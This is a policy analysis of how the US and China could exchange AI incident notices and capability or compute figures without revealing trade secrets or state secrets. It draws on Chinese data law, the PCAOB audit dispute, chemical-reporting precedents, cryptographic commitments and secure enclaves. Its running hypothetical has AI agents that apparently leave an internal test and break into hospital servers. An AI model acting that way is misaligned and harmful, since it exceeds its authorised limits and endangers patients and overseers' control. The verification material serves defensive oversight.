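Since November 2025, companies that run networks have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to Chinese authorities, in most cases within four hours. A Chinese hospital would have to report a break-in by AI agents, but it is less clear whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its own agents had broken into a hospital abroad.

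Chinese officials hold a growing amount of information about AI companies. The American Chamber of Commerce in China notes that amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI and made training data a central concern for regulators. *Legislation Roundup* (Mok, 2026) lists new steps for classifying AI applications by security, which may give officials another set of company records.

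### The rules for officials

Suppose agents running on a Hangzhou developer's model break into a hospital in Ohio, and the developer reports it to the Cyberspace Administration. The officials who read the report have duties of secrecy much like those of their American counterparts. The 2023 measures require inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential. Article 38 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires officials in every state body to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they learn through their work, and forbids them to leak this information or illegally provide it to others.

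The word "illegally" leaves room for lawful transfers, as "not authorized by law" does in the Trade Secrets Act. Chinese law has no well-known equivalent of *Chrysler* to settle what makes a transfer lawful, but a central government decision or an agreement with the United States would presumably be enough. The Administrative Licensing Law supports this reading, because since 2019 it has let agencies disclose a licence applicant's secrets without consent if national security or a major public interest is at stake. An AI filing serves much the same purpose as a licence application, though it is not formally one.

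The Cybersecurity Law also bars officials from using information they obtain while protecting networks for anything other than network security. A warning about the Ohio intrusion would easily count as network security, but a routine exchange of capability scores would be harder to justify.

If the Hangzhou developer objected to the transfer, it would probably have nowhere to challenge it. China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state, such as those in diplomacy. Cory (2026) told a US congressional commission that Chinese data law imposes duties on companies but leaves the state unconstrained, with no independent court to review officials' access to data and no rule requiring that access to be disclosed. Article 38 does bind state bodies, so this is too sweeping as a description of the statutes, but it seems right about what a company could enforce.

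The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, China's main trade-secret statute, has less bearing on official transfers. It defines a trade secret by the familiar three tests and mainly targets competitors and dishonest employees. Wei (2025), in *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)*, compares the old text with the one that took effect on 15 October 2025. Both define a business operator as someone who makes or trades goods or provides services, a definition that does not easily fit a ministry sending a diplomatic warning. The law can also apply to people who are not business operators, but a market regulator is very unlikely to penalise the foreign ministry. The revision extended the law to some conduct abroad. According to China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the revision did not address copying AI models through distillation.

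An official or employee who acts without permission faces a more serious risk. Since March 2021, China's Criminal Law has set a prison term of up to five years, or more in serious cases, for anyone who illegally provides a trade secret to a foreign organisation.

### The rules for companies

Companies have much less freedom than the government. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Early drafts covered only data that a foreign body had requested. As Global Law Office (2021) explains, the final text dropped that condition, so it also covers data that a company volunteers. The Hangzhou developer could not send its server logs to the FBI without that approval, even to show that the intrusion was an accident. CAISI is arguably neither a judicial nor a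 law-enforcement body, but few companies would risk a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) on that argument.

Article 36 also gives the government a way to share. Chinese authorities are to handle foreign requests for data under treaties and agreements, or on the principle of equality and reciprocity. So a treaty isn't essential, and a political understanding that each country will answer the other's requests might be enough. Article 36 does not regulate unrequested warnings from one government to another, so officials giving them are left with the general duty in Article 38.

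Other rules restrict what a developer could send to anyone abroad. Companies need official clearance to export "important data", and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) says high-technology data with national-security relevance is highly likely to qualify, if it isn't already a state secret. Rules from 2021 also forbid anyone who finds an undisclosed software flaw from revealing it to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the agents in Ohio had exploited an undisclosed flaw in American software, the Hangzhou developer could report it to the software's maker but not to CAISI.

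### State secrets

The state-secrets law is the most serious obstacle because a document can become a state secret regardless of its owner's view. The law covers several categories of secrets, including those about economic development, science and technology. A 2024 revision added "work secrets", a lesser class of official information whose release would do some harm. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for buying a database of Chinese oil wells. His defenders said that the authorities had classified the database only after he bought it. The case gives Chinese engineers good reason to be wary of discussing an AI incident with an American official.

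State bodies can still give state secrets to foreigners if they follow the government's procedures. The government also decides what to classify and declassify. The law therefore prevents unauthorised transfers much more effectively than transfers that China's leaders want.

### The dispute over audit papers

A company that lists its shares in the United States must use an auditor that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) can inspect. Congress created the board in 2002 after a series of accounting frauds. Its inspectors read audit work papers, which record what the auditor checked and can include contracts, bank records and customer details.

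China restricted access to these papers in 2009, citing national security. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began trial inspections in 2016, but the Americans found the access insufficient and the talks stalled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Chinese officials often relied on state-secrets law to restrict access, according to DLA Piper (2022). Article 177 of the revised Securities Law gave them another legal ground in March 2020. It bars anyone in China from giving foreign regulators documents about securities business without approval, according to the SEC's *Disclosure Considerations for China-Based Issuers*.

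In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest accounting firms. The affiliates could not comply with both American and Chinese law. Four of the firms eventually paid $500,000 each to settle. Sassi, Hung and Leung (2022), in *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement*, trace the long stalemate to that case.

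Congress changed the incentives with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If Chinese authorities prevented complete inspections for three years in a row, the SEC would have to ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, traded in the United States. The PCAOB determined in December 2021 that China was obstructing inspections, so the ban could have begun in 2024.

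The two countries signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. They did not publish it, reportedly at China's request, and they described it differently. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) from that day listed the American conditions, under which inspectors would choose audits without consulting the Chinese side, see complete audit papers and keep what they needed, and question the staff involved. Beijing Review's *Fact Check* stressed that the arrangement was reciprocal and that Chinese regulators would obtain the papers and pass them on. Both accounts could be true, since the Chinese securities regulator could pass on all the papers without selecting any of them.

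### What the inspectors saw

More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. A second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), from December, reports that they inspected eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC in Hong Kong. They chose from the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to show, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. They read thousands of unredacted pages and took away copies in two batches. Chinese officials also arranged for witnesses to testify in separate investigations.

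The inspectors' access still had limits. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* explains that inspectors could expect to view some restricted data, such as personal information, but not take it away. China also made listed companies primarily responsible for protecting state secrets when they dealt with their auditors. A company could therefore keep a sensitive document out of the auditor's file, and the inspectors would receive a complete, unredacted file that didn't contain it. An AI incident report could have the same weakness if the developer removed the sensitive facts before sending it to the Chinese government.

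The inspectors learned enough to find significant shortcomings in three of PwC's four audits and all four of KPMG's, according to Caixin Global's *US Audit Watchdog Finds Deficiencies in First China Inspection* (2023). Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the next round covered about a dozen companies, including Didi and Tencent Music. In November 2023 the board announced settlements with three Chinese and Hong Kong audit firms. Gensler (2023) linked the settlements to the access China had granted, in *Statement on PCAOB Enforcement Actions Regarding China-based Firms*.

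The agreement is still working, though American officials have become more suspicious of it. In the 2025 speech *Financial Statement Auditors*, a PCAOB board member said that about 70 companies based in mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year, and that most used auditors outside China. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, promised an examination of suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, visited mainland China in October and watched his inspectors work in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes continued full access as the key to further cooperation. China had originally insisted that the inspectors work from Hong Kong, so its officials have apparently grown more comfortable with them.

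### Does AI offer a similar incentive?

The threat of delisting worked because it was credible, it had a deadline, and China could avoid delisting by doing one specific thing. In December 2022 Congress shortened the deadline from three years to two, so China would have less time if it obstructed inspectors again.

That threat would have little effect on China's AI developers. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the best known, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and DeepSeek is privately owned. American stock markets also matter less to Chinese companies than they used to. New Chinese listings there fell to a record low in the first half of 2026, although *Why do mainland Chinese firms refuse to give up on Wall Street* (Wu, 2026) found that many companies were still applying.

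Chinese developers want advanced chips more than anything else from the United States, but Washington is not offering them. When the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions in November, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that these chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Washington can't use a restriction already in force as a threat, and relaxing this one in exchange for incident reports would be very unpopular in Congress.

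Chinese technology companies also have little reason to share information voluntarily. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), a commentary published on the state-run China Economic Net, described a July visit by a US congressional commission that failed to get meetings with some of the leading firms. The commission had recommended tighter export controls the year before, so the companies could reasonably expect that talking to it would hurt them.

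A much smaller incentive might be enough for incident notices, though. After the Ohio intrusion, the Chinese government would have the same reason as Washington to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack, and it would give up almost nothing by saying so. It would also want similar notices about American agents, and the United States could stop sending those if China never sent any. Both governments therefore have a reason to exchange basic facts, but neither has much reason to hand over test results or training methods, and no deadline requires them to decide.

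### Does secrecy law in China yield to politics?

The audit dispute is good evidence that Chinese secrecy law yields to political decisions. Officials let the inspectors in after years of resistance, once the consequences of refusing became serious enough. They did so without first repealing the state-secrets law, the Data Security Law or Article 177, and China had even tightened its data laws in 2021, during the talks. Its securities regulator began helping with American document requests in April 2022, four months before the two sides signed anything.

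These laws are more than a formality. The approval took more than a decade, with over a trillion dollars of shares eventually at stake, and China seems to have used the delay to protect what it cared about most. In May 2022 YJ Fischer, an SEC official, suggested that companies China considered too sensitive to comply could leave American exchanges so that the rest could stay. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist. China gave inspectors access to the companies that remained, but did not have to open the later audits of those that had left.

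The laws also constrain everyone who lacks political approval. Big accounting firms risked punishment in the United States rather than hand over papers without permission. Even after the agreement, Hogan Lovells advised them not to answer American regulators directly without involving the Chinese authorities. An AI company would need to be just as careful, and so would a junior official who received an urgent question from Washington.

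That caution could defeat the purpose of an incident channel, because a warning about runaway agents may be useless after a few hours. To send timely notices, the Chinese government will need to approve them in advance, specifying which office may send them and what facts they may contain. Otherwise the official on duty will probably wait for instructions, even when the notice contains nothing China wants to hide.

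## Which summaries, aggregates and attestations could be sent without revealing a secret?

Officials could send an incident notice within hours if both governments had already agreed what it would contain. Most of the facts that would prevent a dangerous misunderstanding reveal no trade secret. Test scores and training-compute figures are harder to send safely, because a competitor can sometimes work out one company's figure from a combined total. For those, the safest useful message is usually whether a model crossed an agreed threshold.

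### A test for a safe format

Under American law, a message to a rival state is safe if it neither contains a trade secret nor lets the recipient work one out. This test comes from the definition of a trade secret; the law has no special rule for disguising company information before it is sent.

The second condition is harder to apply, because a recipient can combine the message with everything else it knows. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem when it wanted to publish industry totals from the production figures it had collected from factories to track greenhouse gases. *Publication of Certain Aggregated Greenhouse Gas Data* (Gordon and Grogan-McCulloch, 2014) sets out the agency's proposed rules. The EPA would not publish a total if anyone could combine it with public data or "any other data likely to be available to owners or operators" to calculate a company's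 confidential figure. People in an industry know much more about their competitors than the public does. An official writing to Beijing should assume that the recipient also has every earlier message, estimates made by Chinese AI companies and whatever Chinese intelligence has collected.

A message can bear on a secret without revealing it if the recipient learns little new from it. Suppose a Chinese developer already believes that an American model took between 3 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It would learn almost nothing from a statement that the figure is below 10²⁶, but a good deal from a statement that it is 6 × 10²⁵. The American developer probably knows better than any official which estimates are circulating in the industry, so officials should consult it before they choose a format.

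A message that passes this test may still be unlawful. The Trade Secrets Act also covers confidential business information that isn't a trade secret, such as the fact that a developer has suspended a test. Disclosing that fact would probably cause the developer no loss, so a claim for compensation would be very weak. But the official sending it would still need the developer's consent, or authority from a statute or treaty. The main legal benefit of a safe format is that it gives developers less reason to refuse consent and Congress less reason to refuse authority.

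### Ranges, totals and generic names in existing law

Chemical regulators have the most experience of disguising company figures. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, generally forbids the EPA to disclose confidential business information. But the Act (15 U.S.C. § 2613) does not prevent the agency from publishing the total amount of a chemical that companies make, or a range if the total would reveal something confidential. The agency may also describe a production process in the general terms that companies customarily use in public or among themselves.

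The EPA's *Chemical Production Data* gives a range of 70 to 80 billion pounds for the sulphuric acid that 175 sites made or imported in 2019. The range for silica is proportionally much wider, at 1 to 5 billion pounds. Only five sites reported one form of iron ore, and its range is 40 to 50 billion pounds. If the EPA had published the exact total, the owner of one site could have subtracted its own amount and learned the other four's combined total.

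A company that wants to hide the identity of a chemical must give the EPA a generic name to publish instead. The name has to describe the chemical's structure as specifically as practicable without revealing the features that would help a competitor. The company supplies this name with its submission, so officials don't have to invent one later. AI developers could do the same in their incident reports. A developer might describe the method its agents used and add a version for foreign readers, such as "a flaw in remote-access software". An official on duty overnight could then copy the second version into a notice.

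The chemical law also makes it harder for a company to label everything a secret. The company must state that it has taken reasonable measures to protect the information, that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm, and that the information could not be readily discovered by reverse engineering. A company official must certify that the statement is true. Some claims, including those for manufacturing processes, have no fixed expiry date, but others lapse after ten years unless the company renews them. For most AI secrets, two years of protection would probably be enough.

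In an emergency, the EPA must give even protected information to a doctor or first responder who asks for it and has reason to believe it will help. The statute doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. Still, Congress has accepted that people dealing with a chemical spill sometimes need a company's secrets, and staff at a hospital under attack by AI agents could make a similar argument.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, governments send both totals and ranges abroad. Each country declares how much of certain chemicals it produced, imported and exported in the previous year. The UK government's *Aggregate National Data Electronic Declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals* explains the form that British companies complete for each site to supply these figures. A national total gives little protection if only one site makes the chemical,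 because the total is that site's output.

The treaty also requires members to declare the location and owner of each plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of the least restricted listed chemicals. They report the amount as one of five ranges, from 30 to 200 tonnes at the bottom to above 100,000 at the top. Other members can ask the OPCW for the names, addresses, main activities and chemicals of these plants, but the list of what they may receive leaves out the ranges. It includes exact quantities only for past production of chemical weapons. So the negotiators let a rival state learn who makes a chemical, but not even roughly how much. AI developers would want roughly the same treatment for their computing power.

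Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, though they have until August 2027 to do so for older models. They must use the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The developer gives the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times its bottom. The developer doesn't have to reveal the exact mix of sources. If it has licensed data from publishers, it need only say so and state whether the data are text, images or something else.

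The model in the earlier compute example used 20 trillion tokens, so its developer would tick the top box. A competitor that had estimated the model's size at 500 billion parameters could put the bottom of that range into the formula:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵

If the developer had used each token once, the competitor would learn only that training took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which it could probably have guessed.

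The template requires much more detail about websites. A large developer must list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. The Commission wanted the list to be detailed enough for copyright owners to find out whether developers had used their work. California requires high-level summaries for similar purposes, and the judge in *xAI v. Bonta* refused to suspend that requirement. The Commission has no comparable reason to reveal a developer's total computing power, and the template doesn't require it.

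Readers usually can't check these summaries, but a regulator can. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that its AI Office can take enforcement action from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An arrangement with China could work similarly, with each government checking the full record at home and sending only a summary.

### Why totals fail when there are few companies

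Suppose the US government tells Beijing that three American developers used a total of 14 × 10²⁵ operations to train their newest models. A Chinese developer has estimated two of the three figures from the models' speed and price. It puts the first company's at 3 × 10²⁵ and the second's at 5 × 10²⁵. It can then find the third by subtraction:

14 × 10²⁵ − 3 × 10²⁵ − 5 × 10²⁵ = 6 × 10²⁵

Even if each estimate could be 10% too high or too low, the third company's figure must lie between 5.2 × 10²⁵ and 6.8 × 10²⁵, which is precise enough to be valuable.

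The EPA's proposed rules would probably have prevented this. They require data from at least three sites or suppliers with no common owner, which the example satisfies. But they also cap the share of the total that any one owner, or any two combined, can account for. Here the third company accounts for 43% and the two largest together for 79%. The EPA planned to keep both caps secret, presumably because readers could use them to estimate the largest company's share. The total also fails the rule against aggregates that can be worked backwards using other available data.

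The same problem would affect most AI totals, because CAISI had agreements with only five developers in May 2026. It would also affect the FRONTIER Act's yearly incident report, which is meant to hide companies' identities. Congress could at least state the principle clearly, as it did for an older Commerce Department office. The U.S. Code's *Confidential nature of information furnished Bureau* provision bars that office from publishing trade statistics in a way that reveals which firm supplied them.

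A wide range would protect the third company much better. If the message gave the total as between 10 × 10²⁵ and 30 × 10²⁵, the same subtraction would give a figure anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 22 × 10²⁵. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, the company might have used anywhere from 7,000 to 73,000 of them for three months, so the competitor's own guess would be more useful.

Bands would also hide useful information from the Chinese government. If American developers doubled their computing from 12 × 10²⁵ to 24 × 10²⁵ in a year, both totals would fall in the same band and the report would not change. Chinese officials would probably want to know about a sudden increase like that more than anything else. Narrower bands would reveal it sooner but would also make subtraction more accurate. Bands of any width reveal more when a total moves from one to the next, because the reader knows that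 it has just passed the boundary. Yearly reports would make the timing less exact, but the information would be older.

A second report can reveal a company's figure even to a reader with no estimates. Suppose a fourth developer joins the programme and the exact total rises from 14 × 10²⁵ to 18 × 10²⁵. If the other three haven't trained anything new, the newcomer's figure is the difference, 4 × 10²⁵. If both reports gave the broad band instead, 10 × 10²⁵ to 30 × 10²⁵, the reader would learn only that the newcomer had used less than 20 × 10²⁵.

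The government could instead leave newcomers out of the total until three had joined, so that subtracting one report from the next would always give a combined figure for three companies. That might take years, because the industry has so few leading developers. Meanwhile the total would omit the newest developers, which foreign officials probably know least about.

Counts of incidents are much safer to share than totals of computing power. A report that five developers had nine serious incidents in a year reveals little about any of them, and even a competitor that worked out one company's share would gain almost no technical advantage. A count of zero reveals that each company had no incidents, but no developer is likely to object to that.

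### A model incident notice

The hospital in Chengdu is a useful test of how much a notice can leave out. The table shows how an American official could treat each item.

| Field | Treatment | Content of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Send | Duty office, reference number and telephone line |
| Time | Send | Start and end of the intrusion |
| System affected | Send | Name of the hospital and the servers involved |
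| Effect | Send | Kinds of files the agents opened, copied or changed |
| Government's role | Send | Whether any US government body ordered the intrusion |
| Current state | Send with consent | Whether the developer has cut off the agents |
| Software flaw | Generalise | The service to disconnect until its maker issues an update |
| Developer | Generalise | "A private US company", unless it agrees to be named |
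| Model | Generalise | "AI agents", with no name, version or release date |
| Number of copies | Omit | Nothing |
| Agents' methods | Omit | Nothing about how they left the test or broke in |
| Test design and safeguards | Omit | Nothing |

The finished notice could be quite short:

> On 3 March, between 17:10 and 22:10 Beijing time, AI agents run by a private US company entered two servers at a hospital in Chengdu during an internal test. They opened administrative files but copied none. No US government body ordered the intrusion. The company has cut off the agents. The hospital should disconnect its remote-access service until the software's maker issues an update. The duty officer can answer questions on this line.

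A real notice would name the hospital and identify the servers. The hospital's staff could compare the times and files in the notice with their own logs. The sentence about the government would probably take longest to prepare, because the official would have to check it with the military and the intelligence agencies. In a first notice, the official could say that those checks were still under way.

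The software flaw is the hardest item to share safely. If the software's maker doesn't yet know about the flaw, a full description would give the Chinese government a way into every other organisation that uses the software. The developer should tell the maker first. Naming the service still gives a skilled reader a hint about where to look, but the hospital can't protect itself without that information. Once the maker has published an update, a second notice could identify the flaw.

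The hospital's staff need to know whether all the agents have stopped, but they have no use for the number of copies. A competitor would be much more interested in whether there were 40 or 400. The notice also omits whether the model was on sale, because competitors who read "unreleased" would expect a new product.

Leaving out the company's name protects it only modestly, because so few companies could be the one involved. But the notice would confirm very little that a competitor could use. The hospital's logs may already show that somebody's agents were capable of the intrusion.

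Two facts in the draft come from the developer's confidential report: that the agents were part of an internal test and that the company has cut them off. Neither looks like a trade secret, but both might be confidential business information. A developer could agree in advance to let the government send these facts whenever an incident affected a foreign system. If it refused, the official could still send the hospital's name, the statement about the government's own role, and the times, if the government had established them independently.

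### Test results, compute figures and weights

The best format for reporting a dangerous-capability test depends on whether the model is on sale. The Toxic Substances Control Act makes a similar distinction. It does not prevent the EPA from disclosing health and safety studies of chemicals already on sale, but it does not authorize the agency to reveal formulas or manufacturing processes along with them.

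After a model's release, a government could report that it had tested the model's ability to break into networks and that the result was above or below an agreed level. If the level was 10 successful intrusions out of 20, the government would report a model that completed 14 as "above". To interpret the result, the recipient would need to know what kind of test it was, but not the prompts, the model's attempts or the exact score. Before release, even "above" could reveal to competitors what the developer was about to sell, so the government should send it only with the developer's consent.

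Compute is also best reported as above or below a threshold, preferably one that the law already uses, such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53. A developer that publishes safety documents for a model under that law may already have revealed whether the model is above the threshold, so confirming this to Beijing would add little. Saying whether a model is above 5 × 10²⁵ would reveal more, because developers don't routinely disclose that.

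A government could send a fingerprint of a closed model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, but changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. If CAISI tested a model in March and recorded its fingerprint, an inspector with access to the developer's files could check in June whether the same model was in use. A different fingerprint would not prove cheating, because developers often update their models for ordinary reasons.

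### Attestations and commitments

An attestation is a formal statement that something is true, in this case that a company did or did not cross a threshold. It reveals much less than the number itself, as long as the recipient can't keep asking about new thresholds. Suppose a compute figure lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. If Chinese officials could choose each threshold after hearing the last answer, each question could halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. Ten questions would narrow the range to one part in 1,024 and fix the figure to within half a percent. The two governments should therefore agree on one or two thresholds beforehand and not change them.

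The recipient has to take the attestation on trust, but a cryptographic commitment can make it easier to check later. The developer puts the hidden figure and a long random number through a hash function, the same kind of calculation that produces a digital fingerprint, and the American government sends the result to Beijing. Two years later, when the figure has lost most of its value, the developer reveals both numbers. Chinese officials repeat the calculation. If the result matches, they know the figure hasn't changed since it was committed, and they can check it against the original attestation.

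Without the random number, a competitor could find the figure by trial and error. Only about 180 figures with two significant digits lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, so the competitor could within seconds put each of them through the function and see which one matched. A random number of 256 binary digits creates far too many combinations for any computer to try.

A commitment can't prove that the figure was true. A developer that had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations could commit to 6 × 10²⁵ and reveal the same false number two years later. It could also leave an entire training run out of its records, or later refuse to reveal anything. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed figure is below a threshold without revealing the figure, but it can't show that the figure is true either. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) states this limit for a proposed ledger of training records, which can show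 that the records are intact but not that the developer carried out the training correctly.

Researchers have begun to close that gap by checking the training itself. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a compact fingerprint of a model's weights and a fingerprint of the data used at every training step. It occasionally repeats a randomly chosen step to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change in the weights. If the system repeats 1% of steps, a developer that falsifies 300 steps has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of avoiding every check.

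The largest model tested had about 2 billion parameters. Training it took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory, an overhead that many developers could accept. But the model in the compute example was about 250 times larger, and the system also depends on protected software that the developer can't tamper with. A government's engineers might be able to make this work. Whoever checks the record also needs the model's weights, so a Chinese official could not check the record of a closed American model. CAISI could check it and tell Beijing the result, but Beijing would again have to trust CAISI.

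Purely mathematical proofs would require less trust, but according to *OVIG* (2026) they are still costly and difficult to use for routine training of large models. Special hardware might eventually do better. Some designs put a monitoring processor in a sealed case beside the AI chip, where it counts the chip's operations and erases its own secret keys if someone opens the case. A rival state would have physical access to any chips in its own data centres, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that the gap between today's commercial security chips and ones that could resist a state with such access is "substantial but is narrowing".

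### Testing a model without handing it over

CAISI has begun work on a different approach, in which outsiders test a model without seeing it. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data that stay with their owners. The two will use OpenMined's PySyft software to study ways to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or test questions must stay confidential. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards. The announcement does not mention exchanges with foreign governments, but it lists intellectual property and national security among the reasons for secrecy.

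One way to run such a test is inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave can also produce a signed record of exactly which software it is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype. The developer and the tester each check the signed record, then the developer sends the enclave the encrypted model and the tester sends the encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the test without showing either side the other's input, and releases one overall result with a signature that links it to the fingerprints of the model and the test.

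The prototype worked, but it was slow. Schnabl and colleagues used a small open model with 8 billion parameters and compressed it to fit in the enclave, which lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. The enclave ran on ordinary processors and produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside an enclave. The cost of 100,000 tokens rose from $0.12 to $5.80. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cost about five times as much as normal testing.

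Later work has moved closer to the models that matter for an agreement with China. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot in which staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute ran a set of biology questions on an open model that stood in for Anthropic's own. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) reported a pilot with its proprietary Gemini model in which the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the test prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that some of the secret prompts came from Singapore's AI safety institute, so a foreign government's questions were run on a closed American model without that government receiving the model.

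The same method would be harder to use with China than with Singapore, a friendly country. Both sides have to trust the maker of the enclave, which for Schnabl and colleagues was Amazon. Chinese officials might suspect that American intelligence could read their questions or alter the result, and few American developers would put their weights on a Chinese machine. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make the result harder to fake, but Schnabl and colleagues warn that a single compromised enclave could then leak the model or the questions.

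An enclave protects its inputs, but the result may itself be a secret. Chinese officials could use the test to look for commercially valuable abilities as well as dangerous ones if they wrote the questions and the developer couldn't read them. The agreement should limit the enclave to one answer about an agreed threshold, and limit how often each side can ask. Even then, the developer would probably want a neutral expert to read the questions first.

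A successful test applies only to the model in the enclave, and the developer could sell a different version the next day. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that lets a customer detect, with relatively little computation, whether a company is running a model that behaves substantially differently from the one it promised. The method covers the use of a finished model, so it would not help check how the developer trained the model.

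### Is a safe message too vague to build confidence?

A sceptic could argue that these formats fail because any message safe enough for a developer to accept is too vague to reassure a rival government. The draft notice is vulnerable to this objection, because a government that had secretly ordered the intrusion in Chengdu could send the same text, with the correct times and an accurate list of files.

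The notice has to give Chinese officials a plausible explanation before they decide how to respond, along with facts they can check in the hospital's logs. It doesn't have to prove that the intrusion was an accident. Sending a false notice would also be somewhat risky, because an employee, a leaked document or a later investigation might expose it.

The American government could increase that risk to itself by sending a commitment to the developer's full report along with the notice. The commitment would reveal nothing about the agents' methods. If the dispute grew, an expert whom both governments trusted could read the report in a CAISI office, under rules like the managed access that protects chemical plants, and check that nobody had altered it. The report might still be false, but then its writer would have had to invent a consistent story within hours, without knowing what Chinese investigators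 would find.

Vague figures can also be useful if the two governments have agreed how to respond to them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant making the least restricted listed chemicals becomes liable to routine inspection above 200 tonnes a year. The plant declares its output as a range, and 200 tonnes is also the boundary between the two lowest ranges, so inspectors can tell that it is liable without knowing whether it made 300 tonnes or 900. Crossing an AI threshold could similarly trigger a safety test or a meeting of experts, and the exact figure would then matter much less.

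The objection is much stronger for a treaty limiting AI development, because an attestation covers only what a government knows and chooses to declare. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking declared uses of computing power and making sure there are no large undeclared ones. They propose six verification methods, including security features in chips, devices that monitor data centres, and protection for whistleblowers. Governments will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers solve several open problems. Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing and staff interviews, need much less preparation.

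Interviews would again risk revealing secrets, though. An engineer who explains to a Chinese inspector why a data centre was busy in June may give away a training method, and nobody can replace the answer with a range once the inspector has heard it. Developers would want to agree on the questions in advance and have a lawyer in the room.
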